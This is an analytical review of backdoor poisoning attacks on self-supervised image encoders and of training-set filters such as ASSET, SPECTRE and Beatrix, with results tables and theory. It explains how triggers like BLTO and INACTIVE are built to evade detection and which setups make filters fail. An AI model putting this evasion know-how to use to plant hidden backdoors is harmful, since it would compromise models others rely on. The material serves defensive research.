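Filter designers and attackers both have a stake in the results of their tests. Designers know how to run their filter, have time to adjust it, and choose which attacks to include, so a success they report shows how the filter performs under good conditions. Attackers typically run the published code unchanged and have little reason to investigate a poor result. A failure they report is therefore convincing only if the same setup also catches an attack that the filter is known to catch.

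### How ASSET pulls poisons and clean images apart

ASSET trains a separate detector network on the suspect training set and a small clean set. For each image x, the detector outputs k numbers, and the loss measures how uneven they are:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(f_i(x) - \bar f(x)\right)^2$$

Here f̄(x) is the average of the k outputs. Four equal outputs give a loss of 0, while outputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give a loss of 3. The formula contains no labels, so it works on self-supervised data.

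Training alternates between two opposed steps. One lowers the average loss on images from the clean set D_b, and the other raises it on images from the suspect set D:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x\in D_b} L(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} L(x)$$

Clean images in the suspect set look like those in the clean set, so the two steps roughly cancel for them. Nothing in the clean set looks like a poison, so only the second step affects the poisons, and their loss rises.

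On its own, this procedure has trouble with rare poisons, because when a batch contains few of them, it mostly raises the loss of clean images. It also has trouble with backdoors that take many epochs to form, as contrastive ones do. Over a long training run, the detector can memorize which images belong to the suspect set and give all of them a high loss, clean or not.

Pan and colleagues therefore added an inner loop that picks out likely poisons in each batch, so that the second step raises the loss only on those. The inner loop takes the outputs of an encoder trained on the suspect data and trains a two-layer network on them to output 0 for the clean set and 1 for the suspect batch. Clean images appear under both labels and poisons only under 1, so the images with the highest outputs should be mostly poisons. In a supervised test with a visible patch on 5% of the images, the detector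 had a TPR of 39.0% and an FPR of 37.3% without the inner loop, about what random flagging would give. With the inner loop, the TPR was 99.5%.

In the last step, ASSET sets the cutoff by fitting a bell curve to the lower half of the image losses. It then flags every image whose loss is extremely improbable under that curve. This works only if the attacker has poisoned less than half of the data and the losses of clean images form one narrow bell.

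### The designers' tests on self-supervised data

Pan and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with two visible triggers, a checkerboard and the colored square used by Saha and colleagues, adding each to half the images of one class. They also tested CTRL at a 1% poisoning rate. They pretrained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR and compared ASSET with five filters from supervised learning, including SPECTRE, a successor to spectral signatures that uses robust statistics, and Beatrix, which detects unusual correlations among an image's features. Each cell in the middle columns gives the TPR and then the FPR.

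| Filter | Checkerboard | Colored square | CTRL | CTRL poisons left | CTRL ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 500 | 81.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.1%, 7.9% | 0.4%, 7.9% | 1.2%, 1.5% | 494 | 81.3% |
| SPECTRE | 0.6%, 7.9% | 2.4%, 7.8% | 0.4%, 1.5% | 498 | 81.4% |
| Beatrix | 0.9%, 7.9% | 2.8%, 7.8% | 73.4%, 2.8% | 133 | 16.8% |
| Activation clustering | 6.7%, 28.6% | 9.9%, 28.4% | 36.8%, 21.3% | 316 | 36.5% |
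| ABL | 5.8%, 7.6% | 6.2%, 7.6% | 20.2%, 1.3% | 399 | 46.6% |
| ASSET | 91.5%, 0.7% | 96.0%, 0.3% | 97.4%, 0.7% | 13 | 2.5% |

Every filter except SPECTRE detected the faint frequency trigger more easily than the visible ones, probably because the visible attacks were weak.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older filters. Beatrix and activation clustering normally examine one class at a time, but without labels Pan and colleagues had to give them all ten classes at once. They also kept the settings that the original papers recommend for supervised learning. Spectral signatures relies on the direction of greatest variance, which in a mixture of ten classes probably separates classes, such as trucks and birds, rather than poisons and clean images. Activation clustering failed on CTRL even when Li and colleagues supplied labels, so labels alone would not have made it work.

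CTRL's attack success rate falls steadily as fewer poisons remain in the data, from 47% with about 400 left to 37% with about 320 and 17% with about 130. A filter that removes only some of the poisons therefore still weakens this attack.

Pan and colleagues repeated the CTRL test with three more pretraining methods and on ImageNet-100, where they used a small vision transformer. One of these, the masked autoencoder (MAE), is a non-contrastive method that hides part of each image and trains the network to fill it in.

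| Dataset and method | ASR before | TPR | FPR | ASR after | ASR with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 61.4% | 97.4% | 0.69% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo v3 | 56.3% | 98.2% | 0.32% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 39.7% | 94.6% | 0.57% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, MAE | 15.9% | 97.2% | 0.73% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 25.0% | 92.9% | 0.34% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
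| ImageNet-100, MoCo v3 | 23.6% | 91.4% | 0.10% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 40.9% | 97.4% | 0.21% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet-100, MAE | 30.7% | 98.8% | 0.17% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

The first row differs from the previous table, which gives an ASR of 81.4% for the same unfiltered attack. One of the two figures is probably a typo, and the filter's result is good either way.

ASSET also did well when the backdoor had barely formed. With MAE on CIFAR-10, CTRL succeeded only 15.9% of the time, but ASSET found 97% of the poisons. The attacks with visible triggers were also weak, and ASSET found more than 90% of their poisoned images, while the other five filters missed nearly all of them. This is probably because ASSET's detector learns from the images themselves and uses the backdoored encoder only to choose suspected poisons. If so, weak attacks, which leave few traces in the embeddings,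 are less of a problem for ASSET than for other filters.

The designers set the detector's number of outputs, k, to the number of classes, which someone with unlabeled web data may not know. Changing k had little effect. On CTRL, the TPR stayed between 92.6% and 97.4% as k went from 5 to 1,000, though at 1,000 the FPR reached 2.8%, or about 1,400 clean images wrongly flagged.

These tests are the broadest published evaluation of a filter against a frequency trigger in self-supervised learning, and they include retraining. They do not cover an optimized trigger in that setting, or any CTRL poisoning rate other than 1%. The designers did test an optimized trigger, Narcissus, in supervised learning, with only 25 of CIFAR-10's images poisoned. ASSET caught 92% of the poisoned images, and retraining on the filtered data cut the ASR from 99.7% to 9.7%. None of the seven other filters in that comparison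 caught more than 12%.

### Where the clean images come from

The designers took the clean set of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10's test split, which matches the training data perfectly and contains no poisons. They tested other clean sets in supervised learning, with a visible patch on 5% of the images. The number of clean images hardly mattered, as 10 still gave a TPR of 98.2%, but their source mattered more. Clean images from CIFAR-100 worked almost as well as those from CIFAR-10, while images from STL-10, another set of everyday objects, lowered the TPR to 87.3%. When the clean set consisted of traffic signs, the filter flagged every clean training image and none of the poisons.

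Contaminating the supposedly clean images did the most damage. One poison among the 1,000 images lowered the true positive rate from 99.5% to 85.4%, and ten lowered it to 0.16%.

This is a practical problem for anyone filtering a web collection, because the obvious source of matching clean images is the collection itself. At a 1% poisoning rate, a random sample of 1,000 images contains ten poisons on average, the number that disabled the filter. At 0.01%, the sample would have only about a one-in-ten chance of containing a poison. Inspecting the sample by eye would help against a colored square but much less against a faint pattern. These figures come from supervised training, so the exact tolerance in contrastive pretraining is unknown.

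### BLTO's designers run ASSET

ASSET is the only training-set filter among the seven defenses that Sun and colleagues tried on BLTO. They altered 501 truck images in CIFAR-10, pretrained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset and ran ASSET's published code with that encoder. Their table lists a TPR of 5.39% and, in a column headed "FDR", a value of 32.17%.

The table's caption and the accompanying text both call ASSET's 32.17% FDR a false positive rate, which means the filter flagged about 15,900 of the 49,499 clean images. FDR usually stands for false discovery rate, the share of flagged images that are clean, but that definition doesn't fit the reported numbers. ASSET's TPR of 5.39% corresponds to 27 of the 501 poisons, so a false discovery rate near 32% would mean it flagged only about 40 images in total. Flagging 12 clean images along with the 27 poisons would give a rate of 30.8%, and flagging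 13 would give 32.5%, so no whole number of images gives 32.17%.

Flagging images at random at that rate would have caught about 161 poisons. The detector caught 27, too few to be due to chance, so it must have given BLTO's poisons systematically lower losses than it gave many clean images.

The poisons may have looked safer than the average image simply because they are all trucks. The filter flagged about a third of the dataset, roughly three classes' worth of images, which could mean that the detector ended up with high losses for, say, most birds, cats and frogs, and low losses for trucks. The flagging rate for the roughly 4,500 unaltered trucks in the same run could settle this, but the paper gives only the overall rate. If ASSET flagged around 5% of those trucks as well, it failed to tell the poisons from ordinary trucks. If it flagged far more, the trigger itself was making images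 look clean.

An FPR of 32% also suggests that something went wrong before the trigger had any effect. In the designers' main tests on self-supervised data, the FPR never exceeded 0.73%. ASSET's cutoff should flag almost no clean images when their losses form a single narrow bell curve, so in this run the two opposed steps must have failed to cancel for a large share of the clean images. The result is a little like the designers' test without the inner loop, where the FPR was 37.3%.

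BLTO could have caused that failure. ASSET's inner loop needs an encoder whose outputs separate the poisons at least partly, and in Sun and colleagues' plots the triggered images overlap with the trucks. If the inner loop finds no poisons, it passes on unusual clean images, and the outer loop then raises the loss on those. But the overlap alone cannot explain the failure, because CTRL's poisons also mix with their target class and ASSET found them. BLTO's changes differ from image to image and never exceed 8/255 per pixel. Narcissus, which ASSET did find, adds the same pattern to every image, and its limit in Pan and colleagues' test was 16/255.

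The setup could also explain the result. Sun and colleagues do not describe their clean set. If they had sampled it from the poisoned training data, it would have contained about ten poisons. Based on the designers' results, the TPR would then be near zero and the FPR about 3%, so contamination would explain the TPR but not the FPR. Their encoders also differ from Pan and colleagues', as the gap between the two laboratories' ASRs for CTRL shows.

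Running the same code on CTRL's poisons would have separated these explanations. A TPR near 97% would point to BLTO as the cause, and one near 5% would point to the setup. Without that control, the test is good evidence that ASSET does not find BLTO's poisons when run once with the published code, but much weaker evidence that a defender who tuned the filter would also fail. The defender would have a reason to keep tuning, because a filter that flags 16,000 of 50,000 images is plainly not working unless the attacker has poisoned a third of the data.

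Narcissus would be a useful intermediate case. Sun and colleagues adapted it to contrastive pretraining on CIFAR-10, using a stronger pattern of up to 32/255, and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 73% with SimCLR and 59% with BYOL. Running ASSET on those poisons would show whether optimized triggers generally evade ASSET under contrastive learning or only those that change with the image do.

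### An attacker who trains the encoder

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* introduces the attack INACTIVE. As in BadEncoder, the attacker takes a clean, trained encoder, alters its weights to implant a backdoor, and gives it to the victim. At the same time, the attacker trains a small network to add the trigger. One training objective keeps the trigger faint, and another makes it differ from the color changes of ordinary augmentations. The ASR averages 99% across six combinations of pretraining and downstream datasets.

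A victim of this attack has no poisoned training set to filter, so the paper's ASSET test is hard to interpret. The team added its trigger to CIFAR-10, trained an encoder on the altered images and ran ASSET, which had a TPR of 7.14% and an FPR of 1.8%. They do not report whether that encoder contained a working backdoor. If it did not, ASSET had little to detect, although it sometimes succeeds even then, as it did against CTRL's weak attack on MAE.

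The paper also gives the poisoning rate as 100%. Taken literally, this leaves no clean images to compute an FPR from and violates ASSET's requirement that most of the data be clean. The figure may instead mean that the team altered every image of the target class. If so, the filter caught only about 360 of 5,000 poisons, four times as many as random flagging would have caught.

The Beatrix test has a better control because it includes an attack that the detector catches. The team gave Beatrix 500 clean and 500 triggered images, first with BadEncoder, which uses a visible patch, and then with INACTIVE. On a CIFAR-10 encoder, Beatrix caught 499 of BadEncoder's triggered images and none of INACTIVE's. On an STL-10 encoder, it caught 458 of BadEncoder's and 5 of INACTIVE's. It wrongly flagged 24 clean images each time.

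But INACTIVE's attacker controls training, which a data poisoner does not. The training pulls the embeddings of triggered images toward those of real target-class images and penalizes differences between the feature distributions of triggered and clean images, which Beatrix is designed to detect. By contrast, Beatrix caught 73% of CTRL's poisons in Pan and colleagues' test. INACTIVE's results are therefore weak evidence of how well a filter would work on a poisoned dataset.

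The paper's study of human viewers applies more directly, since it requires only the images. Viewers misjudged 31% of CTRL's altered images and 22% of BLTO's, and they made similar numbers of mistakes on clean images. They misjudged about half of INACTIVE's images, the rate expected from guessing. "Imperceptible" therefore overstates how well CTRL and BLTO hide their changes from people who know what to look for.

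### Composite images with a visible patch

In the paper where they retest CTRL and BLTO, Chen and colleagues also propose Noisy Alignment, an attack whose poisons are not designed to be imperceptible. Each poison places a picture of the target class beside an unrelated picture with a colored patch on it. Random cropping tends to put the target class in one view and the patch in the other, and training pulls the representations of the two views together. With poisons making up 0.5% of ImageNet-100, the ASR is 65% to 97%, depending on the pretraining method.

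Chen and colleagues report that detectors struggle with these poisons. Their results support this much more strongly on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of poisons each detector caught, its precision and its AUC (0.5 is random guessing). DeDe is a test-time detector.

| Dataset | Detector | Poisons caught | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Beatrix | 96% | 95% | 0.99 |
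| CIFAR-10 | DECREE | 92% | 89% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeDe | 73% | 81% | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-100 | DECREE | 99% | 50% | 0.31 |
| ImageNet-100 | DeDe | 49% | 57% | 0.58 |

On CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught 66% of plain patched images and a higher share of composites. SSL-Cleanse, which judges the encoder as a whole, missed the backdoor. Only DECREE and DeDe had ImageNet-100 results. On composites from that dataset, DECREE did no better than chance and DeDe only slightly better. Both were also close to chance on plain patched images, each with an AUC of 0.52, so the composites were not the only difficulty.

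The precision figures look high because about half of the images in these tests must have been poisoned. On ImageNet-100, DECREE caught 99% of the poisons at 50% precision, which is what a detector would score by flagging nearly everything in an evenly mixed set. In a training set with 0.5% poisons, Beatrix's precision would be about 9% at the same TPR and FPR. A defender could still accept that, since the filter would discard only about 5% of the clean images. Chen and colleagues did not retrain on filtered data, so the effect on the backdoor is untested, though removing 96% of the poisons would probably weaken it a good deal.

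Some settings favored the defender. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave DECREE its best result, which a defender could not do without knowing the correct answers, and gave the supervised detectors a clean sample of 5% of the data. For DeDe, they used the default threshold. They tested SCAn with two pretraining methods on each dataset. It caught only 12% and 29% of the poisons on CIFAR-10, and 26% and 4% on ImageNet-100, where the 4% was below its false positive rate of 4.9%.

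Chen and colleagues defended against their own attack by changing how images are cropped, without trying to detect poisons. They made every crop cover at least 80% of the image, so that both views contain most of both pictures. This cut the ASR from 82.3% to 0.5%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 66.1% to 42.9%. Removing random cropping altogether gave an ASR of 0.9% and an accuracy of 36.1%. The results confirm that the attack depends on random cropping, but few developers would accept an encoder that had lost a third of its accuracy. A frequency trigger would probably survive the change because its pattern is present in every crop.

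These poisons are easier to filter than those of CTRL or BLTO because each one has a seam between two unrelated pictures. A classifier could learn to recognize the seam without a trained encoder or any knowledge of the trigger. Chen and colleagues also replaced the patch with a trigger blended into the picture, which raised the ASR to 88.2% but did not hide the seam.

### DeDe compares an image with its reconstruction

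*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) describes a detector that, like DEFUSE, compares each incoming image with a reconstruction made from its embedding. The defender trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from the embedding and a few small, randomly chosen patches of the original. The embedding carries information about what the picture shows, and the patches supply color and texture. If a trigger has given an image of a cat the embedding of an airplane, the decoder might produce an airplane in the cat's colors or an unrecognizable image.

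The decoder can be trained without a verified clean set. Hou and colleagues allow either an unlabeled public dataset or part of the encoder's own training data with less than 1% poisons. This is an advantage over ASSET, which they criticize for needing carefully selected clean images.

DeDe's designers report that it works across many attacks, including ones with invisible triggers. Chen and colleagues, who have no stake in DeDe, got less encouraging results but tested only visible patches. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.93 for BadEncoder, 0.82 for plain patched images and 0.87 for composites. On ImageNet-100, it was 0.67, 0.52 and 0.58, respectively.

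Hou and colleagues write that CTRL's triggered images stand out so clearly among the embeddings that any clustering algorithm would find them, whereas Li and colleagues found them mixed with the target class. Part of the disagreement may come from how Hou and colleagues ran the attack. They describe CTRL as training the encoder and the classifier together, while its designers only add altered images to the training data.

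DeDe would be a poor training-set filter, even if one first pretrained an encoder and then scored every training image. It detects a mismatch between what an image shows and where the encoder places it. A cat image carrying the trigger at test time has that mismatch. A CTRL or BLTO poison targeting the truck class does not, because it is a picture of a truck that the encoder places among other trucks. DeDe's decoder would therefore reconstruct a truck, which would match the image.

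## What theory says about separating poisons from clean data

Most of the filters tested so far have only experimental support. Spectral signatures also has a proof, which assumes that the poisons lie far from the clean images. That assumption is harder to meet in contrastive learning, because there are no labels and because of how the method treats a trigger. This helps to explain why the filter caught 96% of the poisons in Pan and colleagues' supervised test but at most 1.2% in their contrastive tests.

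### The spectral test and its condition

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, designed the filter for labeled data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and examines the embeddings of one class at a time. The filter subtracts the class average h̄ from each embedding h_i and finds the direction v, the top singular vector, along which the results vary most. An image's score is the square of its position along v:

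$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisons. The filter removes 1.5 times that many images from every class, highest scores first, and the defender retrains from scratch. With a limit of 500 on CIFAR-10, it discards 7,500 images, of which at least 7,000 are clean.

The idea is that a group of poisons with its own average stretches the data toward itself. Let π be the share of poisons among the images under examination, Σ_D and Σ_W the covariances of the clean images and the poisons, and Δ the difference between their averages. The covariance of the mixture is

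$$\Sigma = (1-\pi)\,\Sigma_D + \pi\,\Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The last term adds a variance of π(1 − π)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two averages. If this variance is large enough, v points close to that line and the poisons get high scores.

Tran and colleagues turn this into a lemma. Suppose neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The two groups are separable if

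$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\pi}$$

Poisons and clean images are separable if some cutoff along v has fewer than a fraction π of the clean images beyond it and fewer than a fraction π of the poisons short of it. A filter using that cutoff would flag more poisons than clean images. For a finite sample, the constant rises from 6 to 10, and the number of poisons must grow with the dimension of the embedding. The paper describes the constants as somewhat arbitrary.

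The filter worked well on the mislabeled poisons it was built for. In eight attacks that each added 500 poisons to a class of 5,000 images, at most 7 poisons remained after filtering, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from about 90% or more to within one percentage point of a clean network's rate.

The filter can work with a smaller gap than the lemma requires. In one of the paper's examples, 500 planes with a trigger and the label "bird" shifted the average embedding of the bird class by 6.19. Since the poisons made up one eleventh of the class, the clean and poisoned averages lay about 68 apart. The largest singular value for the clean birds, 1,194, corresponds to a standard deviation σ of about 17 if it refers to the centered embeddings, as the paper's text indicates. The gap was about 4σ, half of the 8.1σ in the lemma, but the scores still separated clearly. A rougher rule fits better.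 The variance added by the poisons, π(1 − π)‖Δ‖², should exceed σ², where π is the poisoned share and Δ is the difference between the averages. At this share, that takes a gap of 3.5σ.

### Losing the labels

In the CIFAR-10 tests of the frequency trigger CTRL, the 500 poisons are 10% of the target class but only 1% of the unlabeled training set. The table shows how the lemma's distance grows as the poison share falls.

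| Images under examination | Poison share | Distance in the lemma | Finite-sample version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 of the target class, 500 poisoned | 10% | 7.7σ | 10σ |
| 50,000 of all classes, 500 poisoned | 1% | 24.5σ | 31.6σ |
| 142 million, 14,200 poisoned | 0.01% | 245σ | 316σ |

Dropping the labels thus multiplies the required distance by √10, or about 3.2. Under the rougher rule, the planes among the birds would need a gap of about 10σ without labels, instead of 3.5σ with them, but their actual gap was 4σ.

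This assumes a fixed σ, but σ also grows because the clean images now differ by class. A clean class holding 10% of the images adds about nine times as much variance as a 1% group of poisons at the same distance from the rest. Typical members of some class will then most likely get the highest scores.

In one relevant test, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added mislabeled cars to it. The filter removed every poison in all eight runs. That is encouraging, but the merged class had only two similar parts, and the network did not need to keep them apart because it had learned to give them the same label. A contrastive encoder handles ten classes and tends to keep them separate.

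### Whitening and clusters

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for large but harmless variation. Its filter estimates the average and covariance of the clean images with robust statistics, which a minority of bad data cannot distort much. It then whitens all the embeddings, rescaling them so that clean images vary equally in every direction.

Suppose clean embeddings have a variance of 25 along one direction, perhaps one that encodes the picture's background, and 1 along all others. Poisons making up 10% of the class lie 5 units away along one of the other directions. They raise the variance there from 1 to about 3.25, which is still far below 25, so spectral signatures scores images along the background direction instead. Whitening reduces the variance along the background direction to 1, and the poisons' direction then stands out.

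The defender needs a robust estimate of the clean data's covariance. If the defender whitens with the covariance of all the data, poisons included, the poisons' direction has a variance of 1, like every other direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that searching for the top direction then finds the poisons only by chance. In its example, the poisons land near the middle of the clean images, so filtering raises the poisons' share of the data.

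Whitening also shrinks the differences between classes, so it should help somewhat when labels are missing. But robust estimators generally assume that clean data form one well-behaved cloud. Ten classes do not, and the estimators treat a rare kind of clean image as contamination. When Pan and colleagues ran SPECTRE on all ten classes together, it caught 0.4% of CTRL's poisons.

A defender could also cluster the embeddings and run either filter on each cluster. If one cluster held the whole target class and little else, the poison share would return to about 10%. The share stays low if there are too few clusters, but if there are too many, the poisons may make up most of a cluster. A cluster of 450 poisons and 50 clean images, for example, violates the lemma's assumption that poisons are the minority, and the filter would treat the clean images as outliers. The right number of clusters depends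 on how the poisons group together, which the defender does not know in advance.

### Why contrastive training may close the gap

Clustering the data would restore the poison share but not the distance between poisons and clean images. The CTRL paper includes a theorem on why contrastive training should bring triggered images close to the target class. The theorem uses the same mixture model as before, in which a poison's embedding is (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r), where x is a clean target-class image and r is a trigger.

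The proof makes two further assumptions. Training has pulled the two views of any image to a similarity of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, and augmentation does not change the trigger's embedding at all. Embeddings of unrelated images are also close to perpendicular, so their similarity averages zero. Applying the first assumption to a poison and multiplying out the mixture gives

$$f(x)\cdot f(r) \ge 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

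The trigger's embedding must therefore lie close to the target class. If the attacker then adds the trigger to an image x̃ from another class, the part that comes from x̃ averages out, and the expected similarity to a target-class image is at least

$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.14 at α = 0.2, 0.40 at α = 0.5 and 0.55 at its peak near α = 0.78. It falls to 0.40 at α = 0.9 and is negative at α = 0.95. The paper concludes that a trigger fails when it is too weak and also when it is too strong, because an overly strong trigger obscures the image and leaves nothing to link the trigger to the target class.

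A falling lower bound does not prove that the similarity itself falls, so the measured rise and fall of entanglement and ASR supports the conclusion better than the formula does.

The derivation also has a weak step, where it requires a poison's two views to have an inner product near 1. This already forces f(r) toward f(x), because a mixture of two unit vectors has length 1 only if they point the same way. At α = 0.5, a mixture of two perpendicular unit vectors has length 0.71. Contrastive losses, however, compare only directions, and a poison's two views can point the same way even when f(r) and f(x) are perpendicular. Agreement between views is therefore not enough to produce entanglement, and the theorem comes close to assuming its result. It is more useful as a description of an encoder in which the backdoor has formed.

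In such an encoder, the condition for spectral signatures is hard to meet. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the similarity between trigger and target class is at least 0.8, which puts a poison at most 0.32 from its clean original. Two unrelated images are about 1.41 apart. Even if the defender had labels and the poison share were 10%, the lemma would apply only if the clean images of the class had a variance of at most 0.0017 in every direction. If variation between images made up half of the squared length of their embeddings, it would have to spread evenly over at least 300 of the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18 embedding, and the variation in real embeddings is probably much less even.

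Poisons that fail the lemma's condition can still be detected, since the filter can succeed at half the distance the lemma requires. But in practice, the filter has failed when the gap was small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), a supervised study, specified which class the filter should search, and poisons made up more than a tenth of that class. The filter still found no poisons for most pairs of source and target classes. The paper attributes this to the lack of separation between poisons and target images.

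### Why the trigger cannot be an augmentation

An attacker cannot make the trigger as unobtrusive as they like, because contrastive training teaches the encoder to ignore some changes. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, which introduced INACTIVE, includes a theorem about this. It defines a perfectly trained encoder F as one that gives identical embeddings to all augmented versions of any image. If the trigger T is itself one of the augmentations, then for every image x and every augmentation A,

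$$F(T(x)) = F(A(x))$$

An image of a ship with the trigger has the same embedding as a cropped or recolored image of a ship, so the trigger cannot move the embedding to where the trucks are. For example, if grayscale conversion is one of the augmentations, it cannot be the trigger.

The result follows almost directly from the definition, and no real encoder is perfect. Its practical value depends on whether triggers that merely resemble an augmentation also do badly. The INACTIVE paper reports that three invisible triggers from supervised learning worked less well against self-supervised encoders, and that a SimCLR encoder had difficulty telling one of them from ordinary augmentation. Removing the part of the INACTIVE objective that pushes the trigger away from color changes reduced ASR from 99.6% to 67.8% with CIFAR-10 as the downstream task, and from 98.0% to 52.3% with traffic signs. Distance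 from the augmentations therefore helps a trigger considerably, but a trigger can apparently work without much of it.

Most of the evidence comes from attackers who control training, but the theorem also covers data poisoners because it concerns only the finished encoder. The theorem also suggests a defense, since the encoder should learn to ignore the trigger if the victim adds random changes that include or resemble it. In a similar experiment in the CTRL paper, adding random noise of up to 16/255 to the training images left CTRL's ASR high, while noise of 25/255 cut it to 16% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how much noise is enough.

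The attacker's trigger therefore has to meet two conflicting requirements. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) explains that a trigger becomes a stable cue in the embedding space if it persists across augmented views. Under INACTIVE's theorem, the trigger must also not be a change the encoder has learned to disregard. CTRL's pattern meets both requirements when the victim does not use blur, because the pattern survives cropping, and ordinary color shifts do not produce periodic patterns.

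### Whether a working trigger must leave a trace

These constraints might suggest that any trigger strong enough to work is also strong enough to detect. Tran and colleagues make a version of this argument for supervised learning. Training a classifier amplifies the features that predict the label, and in an image of a plane labeled "bird", only the trigger predicts the label. The network has to make the trigger's signal strong enough to override the plane's, and the filter detects that strong signal.

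The trigger in a contrastive poison does not have to override the image's content, because a truck with a faint pattern already belongs with the trucks. If an encoder gave every triggered image an embedding typical of a clean truck, a triggered ship would be embedded among the trucks and the backdoor would work perfectly. The poisoned trucks would stay where they were, so no filter that uses only the embeddings of the training images could pick them out. The backdoor's effect would appear only on triggered images from other classes, and the training set contains no such images.

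Existing attacks do not seem to reach this ideal. CTRL's poisons still cluster more tightly than clean images do. BLTO may come closer. Dai and colleagues say its training matches the distribution of poisoned embeddings to that of clean ones, which hides the poisons from clustering defenses. This is the method's aim, though, and they do not test it with a filter.

Even in the ideal case, the trigger remains in the pixels and the encoder responds to it, so the encoder in effect contains a function that detects the trigger. The difficulty is finding that function without knowing which images are poisoned.

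Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this difficulty has a limit for backdoors in which the secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the training labels. A defender with as many labeled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used can rerun the attacker's training and recover the rule. The attacker also cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

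The theorem does not carry over to CTRL or BLTO. These attacks use no labels, so the encoder learns about the trigger only from the images, and the proof excludes images optimized against the secret rule. The proof also starts from labeled examples of the trigger, which a training-set filter has to find. The closest practical case is SAGE, the filter that starts from a few verified poisons.

### Learning safely and finding the poisons

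A defender mainly wants a safe model. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows that, in one supervised setting, training one on poisoned data is nearly equivalent to finding the poisons. The setting has two classes and mislabeled poisons, and the learner knows every change the attacker might make to an image, but not which one the attacker chose.

A classifier is robust here if it stays accurate under every change in a given set. Filtering means returning a subset of the training data that produces a robust classifier when a learner minimizes its worst-case error on that subset over those changes. The subset may still contain some poisons, as long as they do no harm.

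If poisons make up at most a third of the data, a good filter that keeps nearly all the clean examples yields a robust classifier. Conversely, if poisons make up at most a sixth, a learning method that tolerates twice that share yields a good filter. This equivalence is statistical, and it extends to running time only when the learner can efficiently minimize the worst-case error.

Huang and colleagues cite this result as holding "under mild assumptions" to support filtering the data for CLIP, the image-text method. For image-only pretraining, the assumptions are not mild. An intuitive way to turn a robust classifier into a filter is to discard training images whose labels differ from its predictions. Image-only contrastive pretraining has no labels to compare, and a poisoned image of a truck still shows a truck. A robust encoder would group it with the other trucks, so its position would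 not reveal that it had been altered.

In the test by Sun and colleagues, blur disabled CTRL's backdoor without anyone identifying a single poison. Blurring could still count as a filter in the theorem's sense, one that removes nothing because the poisons no longer do harm. But it would be useless to a defender who wants to trace the attacker or pass the data on to someone who trains without blur.

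Manoj and Blum also explain why backdoors are possible. They define memorization capacity as the number of groups of unnatural inputs that a type of model can label arbitrarily while still classifying natural data correctly. In their setting, a backdoor can succeed only if the capacity is at least one for the groups that the attacker's changes can produce. If natural data occupy s of a linear classifier's d input dimensions and the attacker may add any pattern, the capacity is at least d − s, and a pattern in an unused dimension works as a trigger.

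The number of poisons such an attack needs does not depend on how much clean data the learner has. As a dataset grows, the poisons' share can therefore shrink toward zero while the attack still works, and the distance the spectral lemma requires grows without limit. Large datasets could therefore favor the attacker, at least in supervised learning. The share seems to matter more in image-only pretraining, where CTRL was much weaker at 0.1% poisoning than at 1%, but those tests changed the number and the share of poisons together.

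### Backdoors and natural features

A broader objection is that a filter may not be able to identify poison from the data alone. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger cannot be distinguished from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The resulting classifier was more likely to predict "cat" whenever they added a hat to another image. To flag these pictures without flagging every picture with an unusual accessory, a filter would need an assumption about what sets the hats apart.

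A dataset can also contain such triggers without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier likely to label it "tennis ball", and antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data have natural counterparts to most kinds of injected backdoor. BLTO makes injected and natural triggers still harder to distinguish, because its trigger moved most images to the target class even in the clean encoders that Chen and colleagues tested.

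Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense depends on an assumption, stated or not, and fails when an attacker violates it. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE depend on poisons being separate from clean images in the embeddings. Other defenses depend on the trigger being small, or on poisons lowering accuracy on clean images, which correctly labeled poisons need not do.

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" proposes assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that has it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that have it. The paper argues that if some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, and a defense would have no reason to single out the planted one.

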